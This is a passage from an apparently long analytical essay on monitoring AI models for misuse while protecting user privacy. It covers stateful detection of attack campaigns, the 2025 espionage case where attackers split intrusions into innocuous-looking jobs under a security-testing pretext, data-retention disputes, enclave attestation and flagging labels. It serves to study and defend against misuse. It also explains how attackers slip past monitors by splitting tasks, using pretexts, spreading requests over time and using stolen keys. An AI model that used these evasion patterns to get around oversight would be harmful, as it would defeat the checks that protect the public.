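Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the system added almost no delay.

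The researchers hid 50 attack tasks in harmless traffic, mostly records of coding agents at work, and repeated the test five times with different harmless samples. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
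| 10 | With state | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With state | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One context at a time, more sensitive | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With state, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Keeping state also led to earlier detection. In the slowest cases (the 99th percentile), the stateful system detected an attack after about 25 harmful steps, while the ordinary monitor took 37 and caught fewer campaigns.

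Six testers with full knowledge of how the defence worked then spent two months attacking it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try many versions of it, often from different accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one long conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. Brown and colleagues used the weaknesses the testers found to improve the system, but a determined attacker can still get part of a task past it.

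Keeping state raised detection by a fifth at the same false alarm rate, a modest gain that narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew. The test included at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with ten million in the earlier illustration. A false alarm rate of 1.47% would wrongly flag nearly 15 million of every billion conversations, which may be tolerable if a flag leads to a refusal but not if it leads to human review. The monitor ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a newer model would probably do better.

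Because the design looks for similar requests, it is also better at detecting a group, or one person acting as a group, than someone who plans alone. If a person asks about a building's opening hours on Monday and about ammunition on Friday, the two requests belong in different clusters, and only the account connects them.

A record that links different users' requests intrudes on privacy in a way that a single-user record doesn't. When one user asks something suspicious, a second model may read an unrelated user's stored request, such as a novelist's, as part of the evidence against the first user. No person reads the stored request at that point, but whoever reviews the refusal might.

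### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

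The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Each job was consistent with that claim, because security companies do scan networks and test passwords.

Several facts contradicted the claim, and none of them was visible in a single request:

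- The jobs formed a sequence, from mapping a network to breaking in, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value.
- The same sequence ran against many unrelated organizations at once.
- At its peak the activity reached several operations per second, with thousands of requests in all, which no person could type.
- Far more data went into the model than text came out, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files and not explaining things to someone.

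The last two would show up in counts, times and sizes, without any text, so a provider that kept only metadata could have noticed that something was wrong. But it could not have told espionage from a company's automated overnight testing, or known whom to warn, without knowing what the jobs were and whose systems they touched.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it worked out the attack's full extent, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the data. This kind of investigation depends on stored records of earlier activity, because the first suspicious account leads to others whose conversations nobody had a reason to examine at the time.

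This is strong evidence for keeping records of large automated operations. But a campaign that makes several requests per second is among the most conspicuous kinds of misuse, so its detection is only weak evidence that the same methods would catch a person who has 20 quiet conversations in a month.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, with more safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives 30 days as the minimum and has since added the two models' successors. The rule did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It did affect organizations with *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering, with stated exceptions. These customers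 could keep that arrangement only on other models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate technology buyers, pointed out that the rule overrode agreements these customers had already negotiated and that they could not opt out.

Anthropic's main reason was that campaigns of espionage or data extortion become visible only across many requests, as the espionage case illustrates. A second reason got less attention but may be more persuasive to a business. Someone who steals a customer's password or API key can use the model against that customer's own systems and staff, so the business whose privacy the rule reduces is also the victim. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a company document, Anthropic had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across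 requests over time.

The same document describes an accident that provides a third argument for keeping records. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers used it with the blocking classifiers for biology turned off. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could run a newer model over them afterwards. Leaving aside authorized testing, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and rud.is reports that Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. But the gap lasted eleven months, and if transcripts had been deleted after 30 days, only the last month's would have been left to check. The episode therefore supports keeping records in general more than it supports keeping them for 30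 days.

Stored records help only if someone analyses them. Anthropic's delayed monitoring examined only 0.2% of one portion of its internal traffic, and according to rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led to a higher risk rating that summer took place in that portion.

Besides restricting access to a small group of approved reviewers and logging it, as described earlier, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything but safety. For customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the data is stored in that cloud, and eligible organizations can manage the encryption keys themselves. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged the content or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

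Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported that flagged content can be kept for up to two years. The exception therefore covers the most sensitive material, which is also almost entirely innocent, as the first section calculated. If 0.1% of harmless conversations are falsely flagged and each is kept for the full two years, a user who has 1,000 harmless conversations a year would have, on average, two of them in storage at any time.

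### Customers object

On June 10, one day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Microsoft sells Claude to its own customers but also competes with Anthropic, and a flag could let Anthropic's reviewers see Microsoft's confidential data. Microsoft now warns customers who turn on models of this kind that the provider, not Microsoft, controls the stored data, and that data may be processed outside their region.

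Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, cautioned professionals in those fields against putting sensitive documents into Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks, then restored access on July 1 with the rule unchanged. A law firm owes confidentiality to its clients, who have made no agreement with Anthropic. Willing reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

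Forrester raised a vaguer worry about the 30-day window, which matched a period in a White House order on voluntary sharing of new models with the government. In Forrester's view, the match brought safety monitoring closer to "potential government visibility". But the order concerned access to models, not to customers' conversations, so the matching number is weak evidence for this worry.

Anthropic expected this resistance, writing in its August risk report, as quoted by Axios, that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The next week, OpenAI announced that it would not follow and was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse without giving OpenAI the conversations. Anthropic was also developing a similar system, later named Enterprise Frontier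 Safeguards. The day after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Stack, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had been developing it with more than 100 customers, though the 30-day rule still seemed likely to stay.

The customers had the stronger argument about contracts, since a company that buys zero retention has a right to expect it. The public evidence doesn't settle the argument about detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one, a case of copying a model's abilities, used models that the rule doesn't cover. So Anthropic could find serious campaigns without the rule, but nobody could have counted any that zero retention hid.

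### Breaches, insiders and courts

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more a thief can steal. At the same daily volume, a two-year store holds 24 times as many conversations as a 30-day store. According to rud.is, Anthropic designs the protection of its model weights, the numbers that make up the model, to stop criminals and corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. If a company doesn't promise to protect its most valuable asset from such attackers, it probably can't promise to protect its chat logs from them either.

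Insiders may be the more likely problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. They reached no customer data. Anthropic closed the route the same day an outsider tipped it off, but the route had been open for several weeks. Similarly, an access log that nobody can alter proves afterwards who read a conversation and deters people who know about it, but it doesn't block access at the time.

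A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and in 2025 it sought evidence that people used ChatGPT to get around its paywall. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion conversations that May and also asked the court to make OpenAI keep all chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order the same month, and until late September OpenAI had to keep new chats even if users deleted them.

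The dispute then narrowed to 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search them and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected the offer, citing "multiple layers of protection" for the users, LexisNexis reported in December 2025. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on January 5, 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He found that Wang had properly weighed the users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

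OpenAI complied, masking personal details in the logs and then making them available under controls that limit copying and printing. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The case was ongoing in October 2026.

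One reasonable argument for the court's position is that plaintiffs can't test a defendant's claims if the defendant picks the evidence. But the users were not parties to the case, and no one suspected them of anything. The studies of redaction showed that masking names leaves many people identifiable, so these users' privacy depends mostly on the rules about who may read the logs and what they may do with them. OpenAI notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its own users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

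A provider that stores text for safety can't guarantee that it will be used only for that purpose. Anthropic makes an exception for data it must keep by law, so a court could require it to keep text for years instead of 30 days.

### Checking who the user is

The other way to find repeated misuse is to learn more about accounts and read less of what people write in them. *Account linking* means using a shared payment card, phone number, device or network address to work out that several accounts belong to the same person. It matters because a banned user can open a new account in minutes. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, had a second account.

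In the earlier example, 15 requests brought the odds to 1.4 to 1. If those requests are split equally among three accounts, the odds for each account are only 1 to 41,000. Linking the accounts restores the original odds without anyone reading the requests. But a false link combines evidence about different people. If a nurse who asks about lethal doses shares a home network with a roommate who asks about avoiding the police, the system may mistake them for one person who seems dangerous. A shared payment card is better evidence that two accounts belong to the same person than a shared network address, which everyone in a student residence may have in common.

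*Identity verification* goes further by requiring proof, such as a passport or a company's registration. It makes a ban harder to get around and gives the provider a name if someone is in danger. But it proves only who opened the account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their requests looked to the provider like a legitimate customer's. The only sign of the theft was a change in behaviour, which a provider needs records of earlier use to notice.

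With *vetted access*, a provider checks people before giving them a particular capability. Mythos 5 is open only to approved partners, at first mainly members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, along with the US government and selected biology researchers. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which may refuse a risky question or pass it to a weaker model. Vetting reduces how much the provider has to read, because an unknown user who asks for help with an attack can't get the full capability. It could also spare specialists some false alarms, since a known virologist has an obvious reason to ask about viruses.

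The vetting is only as reliable as whoever does it. The 50,000 contractors who worked without biology classifiers had also been vetted, but only by the vendors that hired them. Vetting also favours established people and organizations. Forrester observed that Mythos, which requires both approval and a large budget, widened the gap between organizations that can afford the best defences and those that can't. An independent security researcher or a student at a little-known university may be as trustworthy as a bank but have no way to show it.

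Requiring identification also takes away anonymity, which some people have good reason to want. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may not want a service tied to her name or to the family's credit card. An employee asking how to report fraud, or a doctor asking about his own addiction, also has good reason to stay anonymous. Dissidents do too, and Anthropic found people using Claude to build surveillance tools that included systems for identifying them. If a provider holds everyone's passport details, someone who steals its chat logs can get the users' legal names as well. Thieves do seek such records. One espionage group described in the same report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

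A provider can limit these drawbacks by asking for proof only when someone wants a dangerous capability, and by letting an outside body confirm that the person is, for example, a licensed researcher without revealing their name. Ordinary use could then stay pseudonymous. This would work well against engineered viruses and attacks on power grids, where the strongest models make a difference. It would do little about someone planning to shoot people or poison a relative, who needs no special capability and would never apply for one.

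## Automated checks that keep the provider's staff from reading

Most of the banks and law firms that resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule could accept monitoring, but they objected to having their clients' text on Anthropic's servers, where its employees might read it. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic offered them similar compromises. Software examines stored conversations over time and sends out only a *safety signal*, a short label such as "cyberattack, high severity".

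In these arrangements, "zero data retention" means that the provider keeps nothing its staff can read. Someone still has to store the text, so the customer may have to keep prompts and responses that it would otherwise have deleted.

The provider's software still reads the text. No provider of ordinary cloud AI can avoid this, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". How far users can rely on the promise about employees depends on what stops employees from using the software's access.

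### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the first of these systems, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately, while Private Safety Processing looks across related interactions for someone who repeatedly probes the safeguards, coordinates several accounts, or disguises an attack as routine research. It is also meant to detect when an AI agent goes wrong, such as by continuing to act after the user has told it to stop.

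For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure they control. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI says its personnel have no copy of those keys. Usually, this kind of key is kept in a service that the customer runs or rents. The provider's software sends the service a request to unlock a record, the service logs the request, and the customer can cut off access at any time. The log shows when the software opened a record, but not what the software did with the text.

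When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it with its own records. Even after an alert, OpenAI's staff don't see the content unless the customer chooses to send the relevant text to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation.

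OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. Its developer documentation now cites the paper and lists Private Safety Processing as one of several data retention tiers.

| Tier | Where the text goes | Human review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, usually for up to 30 days | Possible |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not into the abuse logs, though some features may store it | None |
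| Zero Data Retention | As above, and OpenAI also overrides requests to store the model's responses | None |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | None |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Reviewers may read flagged text |

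Images are an exception. OpenAI scans every image or file on upload for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under zero data retention. US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind, and it could hardly do so responsibly based on the classifier's label alone.

OpenAI can impose the last two tiers in the table. It reserves the right to declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", the customer's text then goes into encrypted logs at OpenAI. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys to these logs, and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper. Who holds them matters because the tier allows human review where the law requires it, so someone must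 be able to decrypt the text.

For at least one interface, OpenAI says Private Retention may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. This is better for privacy than keeping everything, but it makes slow plans spread over many requests harder to detect. Suppose a planner makes 15 requests, none of which is flagged, and the system keeps 1% of unflagged requests. The chance that it keeps at least two of the 15 to compare is about 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the real sampling rate in that description.

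OpenAI can restore human review by applying Safety Retention to a customer when this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Staff may then read anything that the classifiers flag as a possible violation of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's agreement, and these cover far more than severe risks. If OpenAI applied Safety Retention to a company because of one suspected intruder, its staff could also read milder violations by the company's employees. A narrower rule would let staff read only content flagged for the kind of risk that justified Safety Retention.

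### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described an alternative system in September. The customer can keep the monitored data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

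The flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff determine what happened. Many of the customers Anthropic consulted said any human reviewer had to be one of their own employees. A bank's compliance officers, unlike Anthropic employees, may already have clearance to see the non-public information in a flagged conversation.

OpenAI says that it receives a category and a severity. Anthropic's announcement says that customers receive signals, but not whether Anthropic gets a copy or what it would do if a customer ignored one. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who said the companies originally differed over who should hold the case material. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case material with the customer. Anthropic has since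 moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A customer that chooses only customer-owned storage keeps its data in its own cloud, but Anthropic's reviewers may still be able to read it. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of these options, though the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data.

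Accounts of the monitoring period differ. DeepLearning.AI's analysis reports that the 30-day requirement stays and only the storage location changes. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says Anthropic doesn't give the length of the rolling window its systems analyse. An attacker who knew the length could spread requests over a longer period, so there is a reason to keep it secret, but customers then can't judge what the monitoring would miss.

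Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and make it broadly available in the autumn. The sign-up page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying doesn't guarantee access. On November 26, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), still described broad availability as a goal for later that autumn.

In the meantime, eligible customers have ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's own argument for the 30-day rule implies that this leaves a gap. These customers are known and screened, so it may be reasonable to accept the gap in order to keep them. But the arrangement also suggests that the 30-day rule was less essential than Anthropic made it sound in June.

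### Enclaves and attestation

In both systems, the customer has to trust that the provider's software sends out only a label. A contract can require this and an auditor can check compliance, but hardware can provide stronger evidence.

A *secure enclave* is an isolated part of a computer in which a program can work on data that the machine's operator can't read. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. To convince someone elsewhere that a particular program is running there, the enclave uses *attestation*:

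1. The user's device sends the enclave a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The hardware computes a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The chip signs a report with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for. The report contains the hash, the random number and a public encryption key that the enclave has just created.
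4. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with those of the approved programs. If both are right, it encrypts the user's data with the enclave's key and sends it.

In symbols, with *H* for the hash function, *r* for the random number and *pk* for the enclave's public key, the report is

$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{program}),\; r,\; pk\big)$$

Only the enclave has the private key that matches *pk*, so an operator who intercepts the data can't decrypt it. If the operator swaps in a program that also saves a copy of each message, the hash changes and the user's device sends nothing.

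WhatsApp has used such a system since 2025. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a chat can read them. This would normally prevent Meta, WhatsApp's owner, from offering AI summaries of unread messages. With Meta's Private Processing, the phone sends the messages to an enclave in Meta's data centre, but first checks the enclave's attestation against a log of approved software kept by an outside company. An independent relay hides the user's network address. Meta designed the service to keep no messages after it answers, so it does not face the hardest part of safety monitoring, remembering earlier conversations without letting staff read them.

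The announcements of Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards don't mention enclaves, but OpenAI uses them in a companion product, Private Inference, which keeps prompts and responses encrypted outside the isolated hardware while the model works on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI introduced the product at a developer event in September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on November 25. OpenAI has given no date for general release.

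If a provider combined the two, an enclave could unlock a customer's stored history, run the safety check and release only a label. The customer could set its key service to refuse any program with an unapproved hash. OpenAI's staff could then read the text only by changing the program or breaking the hardware.

### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation proves which program is running, but a user also needs to know what that program does. A program that sends every tenth conversation to an employee can still have a valid hash. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. This requires a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source into exactly the same program. If the provider publishes only the hash, outsiders can tell whether the program has changed but not what it does.

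Safety checks also change often because attackers adapt, and each update has a new hash that somebody must review. Customers who insist on inspecting every version would run old classifiers until they finished, while those who approve updates automatically must trust the provider again.

Even a classifier's full source code reveals little about how it behaves, because its decisions depend on millions or billions of numbers that no one can interpret by reading them. An auditor could confirm that the enclave outputs one of 32 permitted labels and still not know how often the label is wrong.

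The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack in which they placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge attestation reports for current Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is much harder for an outside hacker to get than for the company that owns the data centre.

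The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* similarly argues that the private AI systems of Apple, Google and Meta give users real protection, but that users still have to trust the chip maker, the companies that run the network relays, and whatever system monitors for abuse. For safety monitoring, the abuse-monitoring system is the weak point, because its purpose is to send some information about the user out of the enclave.

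Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these technologies give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. But Tetali also lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

### How much a label can reveal

With eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible labels, so each label carries at most five bits of information. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so leaking a 600-character message would take about 120 labels. A provider could make such a leak impractical by capping the number of labels per account.

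A few bits can still reveal a lot about a customer. If a small vaccine company's account is labeled "Biological threat, high severity", OpenAI's staff could infer that the company has begun to work on a dangerous virus, perhaps before its investors know. The same label on the account of a bank with 100,000 employees would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. Neither label is differentially private, because each depends too heavily on a single customer's text, so the only protection is to keep the categories broad and let few people see the labels.

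The list of categories therefore matters more than the length of the label. Software that can detect whether a customer is planning a cyberattack can as easily detect whether a customer is planning to switch to a competitor or whether a group is organizing a protest. A company or government that wanted to know would need to add only one category, and no text would leave the store. In an analysis written before OpenAI's white paper, DeepLearning.AI complained that neither company had disclosed its criteria for judging something unsafe. Publishing the list of categories would let customers notice an addition, and would help attackers much less than publishing the exact criteria.

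### Clearing a false alarm

In the earlier illustration, two independent checks left 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones flagged. A reviewer could separate most of them by reading the text, but a provider that sees only identical labels can't. If it bans every flagged account, it punishes about 11 innocent customers for each guilty one, and if it ignores the labels, the monitoring achieves nothing.

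Both companies answer that customers will sort real alerts from false alarms. This is probably an improvement for ordinary false alarms, because a hospital's security team knows that Dr. Patel works on toxins, while a reviewer at OpenAI would have to guess. But Help Net Security observes that customers must now staff the alert queue. Gogia likewise argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Wells Fargo can afford a team for this, but a software company with 12 employees may have only one person who reads alerts once a week.

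The customer can clear an employee internally, but only the provider can lift its own restriction. OpenAI's appeal process lets the customer submit the relevant text, so a customer may have to reveal private conversations to show that it did nothing wrong. Customers with the strictest duties of confidentiality could have the most trouble appealing. A law firm, for example, may be unable to share a conversation because it can contain material that belongs to a client. The customer could instead add an explanation to its own records and let a stronger model re-examine the case in an enclave and output only a new label. Another option is an outside reviewer whom both sides trust and whom professional rules allow to see the text.

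Employees may not welcome alerts going to their employer instead of the provider. A reviewer at Anthropic is a stranger with no interest in who asked about a pregnancy or how to report fraud, while the employer knows the employee and decides on promotions. Business customers can often read their employees' conversations anyway, so an alert may not give them new access, but it does direct them to particular conversations. The systems protect the customer's secrets from the provider, but the privacy of individual users still depends on the customer's own policies.

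### When the customer is the suspect

Sending the alert to the customer works best when someone has stolen the customer's account. The rightful owner can check whether its own staff made the requests and has good reason to stop the thief. A security team that sees 3,000 requests from a project that closed in March can recognize the problem without Anthropic's help. The alert has to reach someone other than the holder of the stolen account, because a thief who has taken over an administrator's login can dismiss alerts sent to that administrator.

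A dishonest employee is a similar case as long as the employer is honest and the alert goes to someone else. The problem is harder when the customer itself is the offender. A front company for a criminal group would receive a full alert explaining what the system had noticed, and could use it to plan a better attempt.

Suppose that thieves and dishonest employees wrote 60 of the 90 dangerous conversations, and offending customers wrote the other 30. These numbers are invented. If honest customers investigate perfectly, they confirm the 60 and clear the 1,000 harmless ones. The offending customers report that their 30 were legitimate research. The provider receives 1,030 reports of innocence, about one in 34 of them false, and has no text to check them against.

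OpenAI's partial answer is that it can act on a label without the customer's agreement and can move a suspicious customer to Safety Retention, under which staff may read newly flagged text. But OpenAI promises in its documentation to give the customer advance written notice. The notice lets an honest company protect its clients' data, but it also gives a guilty one a chance to stop. That may still prevent harm on OpenAI's service, but it won't produce much evidence for the police. OpenAI could reserve the right to delay notice in emergencies, as some surveillance laws do, but that would weaken a promise that customers value.

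Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss cases where the customer is the offender. The company's main defence is presumably that it checks each organization's eligibility before granting access. OpenAI also requires prior approval for its zero-retention tiers. A large, regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for a ransomware gang, but this defence weakens as the companies extend these systems to smaller businesses.

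A dishonest customer that controls storage could also delete incriminating records before the software compares them with later ones. A provider could detect this by keeping a hash of each record. If a record later disappears or changes, the hashes no longer match, and the provider knows that something is missing without knowing what. If the customer has promised to keep its logs intact, an unexplained gap would itself be grounds for suspending access.

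### Patterns across separate customers

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the threats it wants to detect, and Anthropic says it needs to correlate data "across time and accounts". Neither company has said in its announcement whether the software may compare one customer's text with another's. Comparing text within one customer's store is straightforward, but a group that uses API keys stolen from five customers splits its activity across five stores, each encrypted with a different key.

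Pooled labels would be a poor substitute. Suppose each of 10,000 customers has a 1% chance of a medium-severity cyber alert on any given day. On average, 100 customers would have an alert each day, and that number would usually vary by about ten in either direction. A campaign that sets off alerts at five customers would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

The provider's software could keep more detailed data from each customer and compare it centrally, as Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor does. But a bank that insisted on holding its own keys would hardly want its text, or even its embeddings, in a cluster shared with other companies. Comparing the text inside an attested enclave that releases only a label would be more private, but every customer would have to approve the same program and give that program access to its store.

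Providers keep some information that crosses these boundaries. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customers' content from *system data*, such as account information, metadata and usage statistics, which it collects to run the service. Shared payment details or the same burst of automated requests at several companies could reveal a link. The Chinese espionage operation of 2025 would probably have stood out in such data, but a careful group that copied each victim's normal working hours might not.

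Separation partly makes up for this, because a thief who breaks into one customer's store gets only that customer's conversations, and a court that wants them may have to ask the company that holds them. OpenAI said that the preservation order in the New York Times case didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. DeepLearning.AI asked whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company, which neither company had addressed. The provider's scanning software also becomes an attractive target, because it may have permission to open thousands of stores.

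### Measuring detection from outside

Gogia considers the design of Private Safety Processing entirely feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for decades. He thinks the difficulty is verifying that the monitor works. A year without alerts could mean that a customer had no misuse or that its monitor doesn't work.

Outsiders could test the detection rate with staged cases. With the provider's permission, they would open ordinary-looking accounts, build up history, spread a prepared misuse plan across several weeks of conversations, and check whether the monitor flagged it. If the monitor caught all of 100 such plans, the testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of plans like these. Real offenders may behave differently, but this result would still be more evidence than either company's announcement provides.

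False alarms are harder to test this way because they have to be so rare. If a test produces no false alarms in *n* harmless conversations, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To confirm a rate below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million harmless conversations. Customers have that many, and under both systems they receive the alerts and can look up the text behind them, so they could count how many alerts were real and publish the total. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group of large US financial companies that helped Anthropic design its system, would be well placed to collect these counts from its members. The counts would exclude cases that the monitor missed, and would be reliable only if few customers were offenders themselves.

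According to DeepLearning.AI's analysis, neither company had published an independent audit of its design by September. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, partly in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. If the assessors can include Private Safety Processing, they could test the real system with staged cases and report the result without seeing any customer's text.

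### Consumer accounts

These systems don't cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude through personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't extend to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is also for organizations. Someone planning a shooting or a poisoning alone is much more likely to use a personal account than an organization's. Such people are the hardest to detect, and these systems do little to help find them or to keep reviewers from reading their conversations.

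OpenAI may extend the technology to consumers. Its job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes work on enclaves and end-to-end encryption for ChatGPT and future consumer devices as well as for business customers. Private Inference could carry over to consumers fairly easily, since it only has to protect the text while the model answers. But the safety monitoring depends on the customer having its own records and investigators, which households don't have. If the user holds the only key and receives the full alert, someone planning harm alone would be the first to learn that the system had detected the plan, and the provider would have a label it couldn't check.

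## Encryption that opens only after enough matches

A sealed check depends on software that can read everything but releases only a label. Cryptography can set a stricter limit by keeping the provider from opening encrypted records until an account has produced a set number of matches with a list. The most developed design of this kind is Apple's, announced in August 2021 to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos users upload to iCloud, its online storage. Apple never launched the system, but the published design shows what such a threshold can find and what it must miss.

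### Fingerprints that survive small edits

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by saving a picture at a different size. A *perceptual hash* depends on what the picture looks like. Apple's version, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to turn a picture into a long list of numbers. It then reduces these numbers to single bits, each recording which side of a fixed dividing line the picture falls on (The Eclectic Light Company, *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*, 2021). Resizing or light cropping changes the numbers slightly but seldom moves the picture across a line, so the hash usually stays the same.

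Caudill (2021) notes that PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft tool, gives an altered copy of an image a similar hash, while NeuralHash is meant to give it an identical one. The difference matters because encrypted values are much easier to test for equality than for similarity.

In many countries it is a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, even to search for copies of them. Organizations with legal permission, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, therefore keep the images and give companies only the hashes. Companies can use the hashes to recognize copies of those images, but not to detect new ones.

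### Matching without revealing the list or the photos

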